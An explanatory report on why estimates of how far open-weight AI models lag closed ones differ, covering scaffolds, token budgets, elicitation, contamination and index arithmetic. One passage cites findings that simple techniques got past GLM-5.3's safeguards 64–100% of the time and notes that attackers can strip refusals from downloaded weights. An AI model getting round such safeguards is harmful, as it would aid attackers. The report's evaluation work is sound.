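# How unequal testing distorts measured capability gaps between AI model families

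## How far behind are open-weight models said to be, and why do the answers differ?

Some AI companies publish a language model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many of the strongest of these open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Other companies, among them OpenAI with GPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep the parameters private. Outsiders can use these closed models only through a service that the developer or a licensed provider runs. The strongest models have so far been closed. People usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time between the release of a model in the leading group and the release of the first model in the trailing group that matches it.

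Six estimates of that lag from 2026 run from about three months to about eight. Two come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress: one for general ability, and one for cybersecurity, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, presented in October. Two come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and followed it with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute contributed AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent estimate is from a machine-learning writer, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

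| Who | When | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Leading models since January, averaged | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, general | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
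| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |

CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it did not state the lag in months. Raschka's figure of 93 days runs to 3 December, the day of writing. Under the definition above, the lag is 64 days, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The same author, using the same index and model, can therefore report a lag of about two months or three depending on the end date.

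The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the gap at four months for general ability and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. But estimates also differ for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind according to CAISI, five on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, and 2.2 on the chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Forecasts have been no more reliable. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended one index's trend line until the gap reached zero, although the average gap over its 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka counted a gap of 93 days.

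### Who uses the number

The lag gives network defenders who have access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable. AISI gives this as a reason for measuring the gap. A six-month repair programme, for example, would finish in time if the lag were eight months but not if it were four. For the same reason, in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build working cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought this preparation time was largely gone. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model anyone could download was also strong at building such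 attacks from start to finish.

The number also matters to officials who set export controls, because it bears on whether restrictions on advanced chips are holding Chinese developers back. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which administers those controls, and its charts compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed with open. The two comparisons largely overlap for now because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, but Amazon's Ergo is both American and open-weight, and Raschka put it 175 days behind at release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also talking about a country rather than open-weight models when he said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported.

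Buyers mostly want to know whether a cheaper model is good enough, even if it is less capable than the newest ones. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The saving was smaller in AISI's tests. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

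### How a model gets a score

All of these estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks ask questions and check the replies. Others test the model as an agent, which can act (run commands, edit files) and see the results before it acts again. A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software to carry out its commands and return the output. This software is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness, and it consists of the system prompt, the tools, the handling of memory, and the rules for retrying and stopping.

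SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that CAISI used, shows how many choices the tester has to make. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source project, such as the web framework Django, and the agent has to fix the code. Suppose the report describes a date filter that returns the wrong rows. An attempt goes roughly as follows, with the tester's choices in italics.

1. The tester gets the model running. *On whose servers, and at what numerical precision?* CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers in a compressed number format, FP8, because Z.ai itself seemed to serve the model that way. With a closed model the developer settles this, and the tester picks the version and the reasoning effort.
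2. The scaffold sends a first message with instructions, a list of tools and the bug report. *What do the instructions say, and which tools are on the list?* Wording alone can matter. On mathematics benchmarks GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt from Z.ai that fixed the format of the answer.
3. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for the filter function. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output. *If the command has a typing error, does the scaffold send back an error message, try again, or end the attempt?*
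4. The cycle repeats. The model opens a file, changes a line, runs the project's tests, gets a failure message and changes the line again. The scaffold resends the growing history at every turn. *When the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, does the scaffold cut it or summarise it?*
5. All this reading and writing uses up tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *How large is the token budget, and what counts against it?* CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task. Text the model wrote counted in full, while new input counted at 23% and total input at 2%. A model that reasons at length runs out sooner under that rule than one that reads a lot and writes little.
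6. The model announces that the bug is fixed. *Does the scaffold accept this, or does it ask the model to check its work first?*
7. The tester runs a set of tests on the repaired code. *How many attempts does the model get, and what counts as success?* CAISI reports the share of relevant tests that pass, and a stricter tester could demand all of them. On its short cybersecurity tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts and averaged the results.

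Each of these choices can change a model's score, even though none is a property of the model. CAISI notes that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget are the likely causes.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. It covers all the choices above, plus fine-tuning, which is extra training for the kind of task at hand. The elicitation shortfall is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it could reach with better elicitation, and it can be large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models by the length of the hacking tasks they could manage, in hours of human work. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget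 of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so a test can understate the stronger side of a comparison as well as the weaker one.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores, because the model has already seen the questions or answers in its training data or finds them during the test. The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, whose questions are unpublished. CAISI built its own, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

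### What a measured gap contains

For any one model, then, the recorded score is the score it could reach, minus the elicitation shortfall, plus whatever contamination added, plus or minus chance. Writing that down for the leading model and for the trailing one, and subtracting, gives

> measured gap = true gap + (shortfall of the trailing model − shortfall of the leading model) + differences due to contamination and chance

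A hypothetical example shows how unequal testing changes the measured gap. Suppose a closed model could reach 60% on a benchmark and an open-weight model 50%, a true gap of 10 points. If poor elicitation lowers each score by 5 points, the models score 55% and 45%. Both scores are too low, but the gap is still 10 points. Now suppose the testers spent months adjusting their scaffold to the closed model and only an afternoon connecting the open-weight model. If the closed model loses 2 points and the open-weight model loses 8, they score 58% and 42%, and the gap grows to 16 points. If the closed model loses 8 and the open-weight model loses 2, the gap shrinks to 4. In that second case, the two would tie if the open-weight model had also gained 4 points from seeing leaked questions.

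If a test understates two models' capabilities by the same amount, the measured gap between them is still accurate, so even a crude test can give a good comparison. A tester who improves elicitation for only one model makes that model's score more accurate, but may make the comparison worse by making the shortfalls unequal.

The AISI study provides some evidence that a tight token limit lowers the scores of open and closed models by about the same amount. Its short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, close to the smaller of the Lyptus budgets, which may well have held the stronger models back. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used 96 tasks instead of 70, the two open-weight models still matched the same closed models. This check is coarse because those closed models came out months apart, and a modest shift in scores need not change which of them is the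 nearest match.

AISI also concedes that it probably underestimated the open-weight models' maximum capability slightly, since it did no elicitation work specific to them. This would make the measured lag too long only if AISI underestimated the closed models by less.

Measuring the gap in months adds a complication, because it compares the open-weight model with the older closed model it has just caught up with, not with today's leader. If a tester scored the older model in February with a plain scaffold and tests the new open-weight model in June with a better one, the lag comes out too short, because the weaker scaffold lowered the closed model's score. This can happen without anyone favouring either side.

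In the PortBench results that CAISI published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, with margins of error of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The difference could be due to chance, so the scores don't show which model is better at the task.

### Which gap is the true one

The formula doesn't define the "score a model could reach", which depends on who is trying and how hard. The true gap therefore has a value only once a target is chosen, and two targets are common. Maximum capability is the best that a skilled, well-funded team could get from the model, with the best scaffold, a generous budget, fine-tuning where possible and no refusals. Capability under typical use is what an ordinary customer gets from the model as sold or downloaded, with default settings and the safeguards on. The true gap is the difference between two models' scores when both are measured against the same target,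 without contamination and with enough repetitions to average out chance. It can be wide for one target and narrow for the other.

Published tests often mix measuring a model's maximum capability with measuring what users get. CAISI had the system-level safeguards on the closed models switched off for its capability tests, explicitly to measure their maximum. But it used a plain general-purpose scaffold with a fixed token budget, which nobody would choose if the maximum were the only aim, and it ran GLM-5.2 in the compressed format because users seemed to get that version. Each decision is defensible, but the resulting six-month estimate doesn't quite measure either the lag in maximum capability or the lag a customer would notice.

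A buyer needs the typical-use figure. Defenders need a figure closer to the maximum, since an attacker with the weights can remove a model's refusals and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Export-control officials also want the maximum, ideally including unreleased models, which the usual definition of lag leaves out. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

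For attackers, the relevant comparison is between a fully unlocked open-weight model and a closed model with its safeguards in place, because those are the versions they can get. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells the Claude models, so it has an interest in that result. If the result holds, an open-weight model could be months behind whether both models are tested with safeguards or both without, and still be the most capable model an attacker can use.

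## How is a difference in scores turned into months?

Benchmarks measure the gap between two models in percentage points, which don't correspond to a fixed amount of time. Ten points can represent a few weeks of progress on one benchmark and most of a year on another. To convert scores into months, testers have to find out when closed models were as capable as the open-weight model is today. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale and looks up when closed models reached that level. CAISI builds a similar scale from individual questions and draws trend lines through the results. Testers can also skip the scale and measure how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's earlier score.

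### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Most models have never taken most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old models, so two models from different years may not share a useful test. The index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, links such models through others that were tested on both models' benchmarks.

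The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

> expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

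To see how the linking works, suppose an older model took only test A and scored 73%, and a newer model took only test B and scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on A and 50% on B. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above A's difficulty and equal to B's, so B is 20 points harder than A. The older model is 10 points above A's difficulty and the newer one is 20 points above it. The newer model is therefore 10 points ahead, although the two never took the same test. Epoch's software does this for every model and benchmark at once, estimating the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

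The index's unit is arbitrary, fixed by Epoch AI's choice to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch says that, in theory, a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of such steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This objection matters less for a lag than for most uses of the index, because finding which closed model an open-weight model has caught up with requires only the right order of models and their dates. It starts to matter when someone converts a gap in points into months by dividing it by a rate of progress.

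Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but it collects other scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. This is a more serious weakness for anyone worried about unequal testing, because any elicitation shortfall in the collected scores affects the index and therefore the estimates in months.

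### How 8 points became four months

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by four months and by 8 index points. It measured the two figures separately rather than converting one into the other.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch subtracted the score of the best open-weight model from the score of the best model of any kind. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. To convert the gap into months, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than it. The time elapsed since that date is the lag for that day, and the average lag was four months.

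To test whether the old record holder was "not significantly better" than the open-weight model, Epoch drew random samples from its benchmark scores and refitted the index to each one. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this rule can change the measured lag. A later table by Epoch AI gives it 151.0 points. The record holders around that level were GPT-5 Pro (150.3, from 7 October 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (153.1, from 18 November) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1, from 11 December). Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so without the 5% rule its lag counts from 17 November, the last day before Gemini 3 Pro took the record, and is 154 days (5.1 months). But the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap enough that the 5% rule would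 probably treat them as level. The lag would then count from 10 December and fall to 131 days (4.3 months). This report counts lag from the release of the matched model rather than from the end of its time at the top, so here Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 Pro after 195 days (6.4 months).

Epoch's average lag over the whole period would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. The lenient rule also tends to shorten the lag when measurement is noisier, because a model with a less certain score can more easily come out ahead in 5% of the refits.

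Dividing the point gap by the rate of progress gives yet another answer. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. But progress was faster just before the study. The record rose from 150.3 to 161.7 between October 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace 8 points take about four and a half months. The choice of period matters more if the data go further back, because the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

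### CAISI's scale of odds

CAISI works with individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. It borrowed its method, item response theory, from exam design, where testers use students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the AI models as the students and uses the simplest version:

> p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a question, θ is the model's capability and δ is the question's difficulty. There is no slope, so CAISI assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Rearranged, the formula reads

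> ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models face the same question, subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's cancels out the question's difficulty, so the difference is the same on every question.

CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success, as in chess ratings. One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. How much that raises the chance of success depends on the question.

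| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The factor of 14 applies to single questions, not to a benchmark's average. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions, a weaker model with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of answering them correctly would average 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 on every question would raise that average to about 79%, which improves the odds of the average less than fourfold. CAISI's results look similar. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Converting benchmark averages straight into points will usually give too small a gap.

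CAISI converts scores into months by plotting the models' capabilities against their release dates. It fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it beats every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which was roughly eight months in May. In July CAISI fitted the lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because o1 was the first leading model to reason before answering. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 directly, without a trend line. AISI got its range of 4–7 months the same way, by finding closed models that performed similarly.

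CAISI has one clear advantage over Epoch for studying unequal testing, because it ran the models itself with a common scaffold and controlled token budgets. However, it fitted its scale to only 35 models, while a human exam may have thousands of candidates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard estimation tools were built for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks typically have few test-takers and very many questions, and the test-takers' abilities may bunch together.

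### What a scaffold fault costs in months

CAISI's scale makes it possible to estimate how much a testing error changes the lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.5 followed about 8.5 months later, on 23 April 2026. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the frontier (the best capability of any model so far) rose by 460 points in that time, or roughly 54 points a month.

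Now suppose a fault in the scaffold, such as misreading some commands, affects only the open-weight model and lowers that model's chance of success from 52% to 44% on every task. The log-odds fall by 0.32, from 0.08 to −0.24. Multiplied by 174, that is a drop of about 56 points. At 54 points a month, the fault adds about one month to the lag.

The result is different if the 8-point drop is in the average of a benchmark with mixed questions, such as the one with hard, medium and easy thirds above, rather than on every task. The model's capability then has to fall by about 121 points to produce the drop, because a modest change in capability hardly affects the scores on very easy or very hard questions. The same drop in the reported score would then add more than two months.

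The monthly rate is also rough. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored 999. Scores rose by about 33 points a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and by about 100 a month between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The 56-point fault equals 1.7 months at the slower rate and about half a month at the faster one. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also each have a margin of error of 28 points, about half a month at the average rate, not counting any fault in the scaffold. A one-month error would be hard to notice in a lag of eight months, but it would be a quarter of a lag of four.

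### Timing the crossings

The threshold-crossing method avoids most of this arithmetic. It goes as follows.

1. Choose a benchmark and mark off thresholds, for example every 5 percentage points.
2. When a closed model first reaches a threshold, start a clock.
3. When an open-weight model first reaches the same threshold, stop the clock. The time on it is one reading of the lag.
4. If the same pair of models starts and stops the clocks at several thresholds on one benchmark, count the pair once.
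5. Repeat for other benchmarks and average the readings over time.

Nothing here depends on how hard the questions are or whether one point is worth as much as another. The method works on any score that rises with capability, including a composite index. Applied to Epoch AI's table, with thresholds every 5 index points, it gives these readings:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
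|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 140 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (new version), 28 May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 145 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a variant in which the threshold is the score of each record-setting open-weight model. The lag is the time from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least that high to the open-weight model's release. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, whereas CAISI had found a lag of about six. The difference is even larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months against CAISI's eight. The conversion methods are too similar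 to explain that difference, so most of it must come from the scores themselves.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these estimates measure backwards from the best open-weight model to the closed model it has caught up with. Defenders would rather know how long an open-weight model will take to match the newest closed model, and the two figures can differ widely.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 144.8 points. Closed models had first passed that level 113 days earlier with o3, so the backward-looking lag was 3.7 months. But no open-weight model reached GPT-5's own score until GLM-5.1 did eight months later. A defender who had treated the 3.7 months as preparation time would have expected a match by late November 2025, more than four months too early. In this case the defender would have had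 more time than expected, but would have less if open-weight models began improving faster.

The forward-looking lag is only known once an open-weight model has caught up. If a chart of the lag over time plots each reading at the date of the closed model, its most recent part can contain only short lags, because the longer ones haven't ended yet. The lag will seem to shrink even if nothing has changed. Plotting each reading at the date of the open-weight model that caught up avoids this, and is the better choice for a chart that runs up to the present.

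### Missing models, lucky scores and worn-out tests

The date of a first crossing depends on which models were tested. At the 140 threshold in the table above, the lag is 5.3 months. If nobody had tested o1, the lag would have started with o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and been 3.8 months. If nobody had tested the new version of DeepSeek-R1, the lag would have ended with Kimi K2 on 12 July and been 6.8 months. Omitting a single model can therefore shorten or lengthen the measured lag by a month and a half. Someone using this method has to consider at every threshold whether an untested model would probably have crossed first, and discard the reading if so. This takes judgement, so two careful people may discard different readings.

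Epoch's index handles missing scores better, since a model needs only some benchmarks in common with others. It still can't include models that have hardly any public scores, such as those that laboratories keep private. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be larger than the measured one, both because these models are left out and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

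Chance affects the lag most when a score is close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 144.99 and so missed the 145 threshold by a hundredth of a point. Had it reached 145, the lag there would be 5.5 months instead of 6.7. GPT-5 is exactly at the highest threshold, 150, because Epoch fixed its score there. If that threshold were 150.1, the first model to reach it would be GPT-5 Pro, two months later, and the lag would fall from 8.0 months to 6.0. The margins of error on these scores span three or four points, so the steady rise in the lag down the table is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

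The side with more models tested is also more likely to cross a threshold by luck. Suppose a closed model's true score is 58%, the threshold is 60%, and chance moves scores by about 3 points either way (one standard deviation). The model has about a one-in-four chance of crossing. If four equally good closed models take the test, the chance that at least one crosses is 69%. Where a benchmark includes more closed models than open-weight ones, as many do, the closed side will tend to be recorded as crossing a little too early, which makes the measured lag too long. Running each model several times and averaging the scores reduces this error.

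Past scores can change as well. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2 134.8 points in October 2025, but its score in the later table is 140.6. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, and it has also changed its statistical method. Although the model itself did not change, Kimi K2 is just below the 135 threshold on the old figures and above 140 on the new ones.

Saturated tests, on which nearly every strong model scores close to 100%, cause a different problem. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 97.8% for GLM-5.2 and 95.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, which is less saturated, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. A threshold of 95% on the mathematics test would therefore make GLM-5.2 look level with a much stronger model. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve this. Going from 56 correct answers to 57 roughly doubles the odds, so on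 this test alone, one more correct answer would be worth about 120 points on CAISI's scale, or more than two months of progress. Fitting many benchmarks together reduces the distortion, because harder tests then supply most of the information.

Very hard tests have the same weakness. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores provide little information about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

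### The frontier rises in jumps

The record score rises only when somebody releases a better model, and then stays flat until the next one. A matching method follows these steps, so a small error in an open-weight model's score can change the lag a little or a lot, depending on where the score falls relative to them. A trend line smooths out the steps, which can give the impression that a small error in the score always produces a small error in the lag.

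DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has 149.2 points in Epoch AI's table, just under GPT-5's 150.0. If a model must score strictly higher than the record holder to lead, V4 Pro would last have led on 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 came out, so its lag is 261 days. With about 0.8 points more, it would have passed GPT-5, and the lag would have been 200 days. With 1.1 points more than its actual score, it would also have passed GPT-5 Pro, which improved on GPT-5 by only 0.3, and the lag would have been 158 days. An error of 1.1 points could therefore change the lag by 103 days, more than three months, although at the average rate of 14 points a year, 1.1 points are worth less than one month.

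A further 2.7 points from there would not have changed the lag, because the next record, Gemini 3 Pro's, was that much higher. A scaffold that lowered the model's score by 2 points could therefore add more than three months to its lag or nothing, depending on where the score fell relative to the records. Epoch's 5% rule and its averaging over many days smooth out some of this effect. A lag quoted for one model from one match is not smoothed in this way, so it helps to check how far away the next closed models were on either side.

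### Which date counts as the release

Every method here uses release dates, but laboratories differ in how long they wait to release a finished model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese laboratories keep up, estimates that Z.ai probably waits days, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months. According to this analysis, Chinese laboratories keep improving their models' benchmark results during the time that American ones spend on pre-release testing.

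Suppose a closed laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight laboratory finishes an equally good one in August and releases it within days. The releases are four months apart, but the second laboratory reached that capability seven months after the first. If three months were a typical wait, Epoch's four-month lag would correspond to about seven months of technical progress. The waiting times are an outside observer's estimate, so the size of the correction is uncertain, but it clearly makes the lag longer.

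The time laboratories wait before releasing a model can also change. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If closed laboratories hold their models back for longer, the lag between releases shrinks even if open-weight laboratories are catching up no faster.

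Open-weight models don't always have a single release date either. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, customers could use it only through the company's coding subscription. Access for other software was to follow, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks later. For security work, it first gave the model to selected partners in controlled settings. A programmer who pays for the subscription could reasonably count from the announcement, while an attacker who wants to remove the safeguards would count from the day the weights are published. An official judging whether chip restrictions slow Chinese developers down would want to know when each laboratory finished training, which can only be roughly estimated from release dates.

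## How far can a change of scaffold move the gap?

Running every model in a common scaffold looks like the obvious way to make a comparison fair. It makes the software equal, but not necessarily the elicitation shortfalls, because a scaffold that suits one model may hinder another. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, separates these effects by treating a score as a sum:

> score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + chance

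The model effect is how far a model's mean score across all the scaffolds lies above or below the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same thing for a scaffold across all the models. The interaction is what remains for one particular pairing, after allowing for how good the model and the scaffold are in general. When two models run in the same scaffold, the average and the scaffold effect cancel out:

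> measured gap = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + chance

Only chance and the model-by-scaffold interaction can therefore distort a comparison in a common scaffold. Recent experiments give different estimates of how large this interaction is.

### Four scaffolds, four gaps

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two closed models and three open-weight ones in four common scaffolds: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. They kept each scaffold's default settings where they could, requested high reasoning effort in every run, and accessed each model through its developer's own service. The hardest of their three benchmarks consisted of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, each marked pass or fail, with an eight-hour limit per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and the last column gives the best closed score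 minus the best open-weight score.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 31.7 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 28.6 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 12.7 |

The gap is about 16, 10, 29 or 13 points, depending on the scaffold. Using the log-odds scale and average rate of progress from the previous section, the gap equals a little over one month of progress in DeepSeek Harness and nearly four months in PI. Both estimates are probably too low, because converting benchmark averages usually understates a gap.

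Each of the four gaps compares scores from the same scaffold. On this benchmark, requiring testers to use the same scaffold for every model would not have narrowed the range of possible gaps. The largest gap that mixing scaffolds could produce is between the highest closed score and GLM-5.3's lowest score, and both come from PI. The smallest is also already in the table, in the row for DeepSeek Harness.

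Gaps between individual models move even more. Claude Opus 5 leads GLM-5.3 by 16 points in OpenHands, ties with it in openJiuwen, and trails it by 2 points in PI and by 8 in DeepSeek Harness. Claude's average lead across OpenHands and DeepSeek Harness is 4 points, and the interaction between model and scaffold adds 12 points to that lead in OpenHands and subtracts 12 in DeepSeek Harness. The swing is larger between the two closed models, Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI.

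The gap moves less on the other two benchmarks, which give partial credit. On TUA-Bench, which covers general work at a terminal, the best closed model leads the best open-weight model by 2.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the scaffold. On ALE-CLI, a set of professional tasks, the lead ranges from 1.8 to 10.4 points. PI produces the widest gap on all three benchmarks. A closed model has the highest score in all twelve combinations of scaffold and benchmark.

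### How a scaffold loses a task

Li and colleagues also read transcripts of the same model attempting the same task in different scaffolds. In ten such pairs, they found 192 points where something had gone wrong and the agent could have reacted. The models started 180 of the 192 reactions themselves. Diagnosing the fault or making a targeted repair resolved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. The models could mostly fix their mistakes, so a lot depended on whether the scaffold showed them the mistake and let them continue.

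A missing timeout is the simplest way for this to fail. PI's shell, the program that runs the model's commands, waits indefinitely for a command to finish unless the model sets a time limit. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It started the image editor GIMP with a script that never closed the program. In PI the command never returned, so Kimi received no further message and the run failed at the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but there the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script lacked a quit command, found that GIMP had saved the finished image anyway, checked it and passed, all within 11 minutes.

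In the PI scaffold, 34 runs across Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench ended in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra is less exposed to this fault because it sets its own timeouts on 56–67% of its shell commands in PI. Its best scores on Terminal-Bench 4 and ALE-CLI both come from PI.

OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats an identical failing action several times, which saves money if the model really is stuck. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text it was supposed to insert. On a task about repairing a payments system, Kimi had finished its design when it sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

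Output caps, which limit the length of a single response, also affect models unequally. If a response hits the cap, PI ends the run, while OpenHands lets the model continue. openJiuwen keeps the unfinished reasoning and asks the model to continue. It did this in 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero. PI's rule is more likely to end the runs of a model that writes long stretches of reasoning than those of one that works in short steps.

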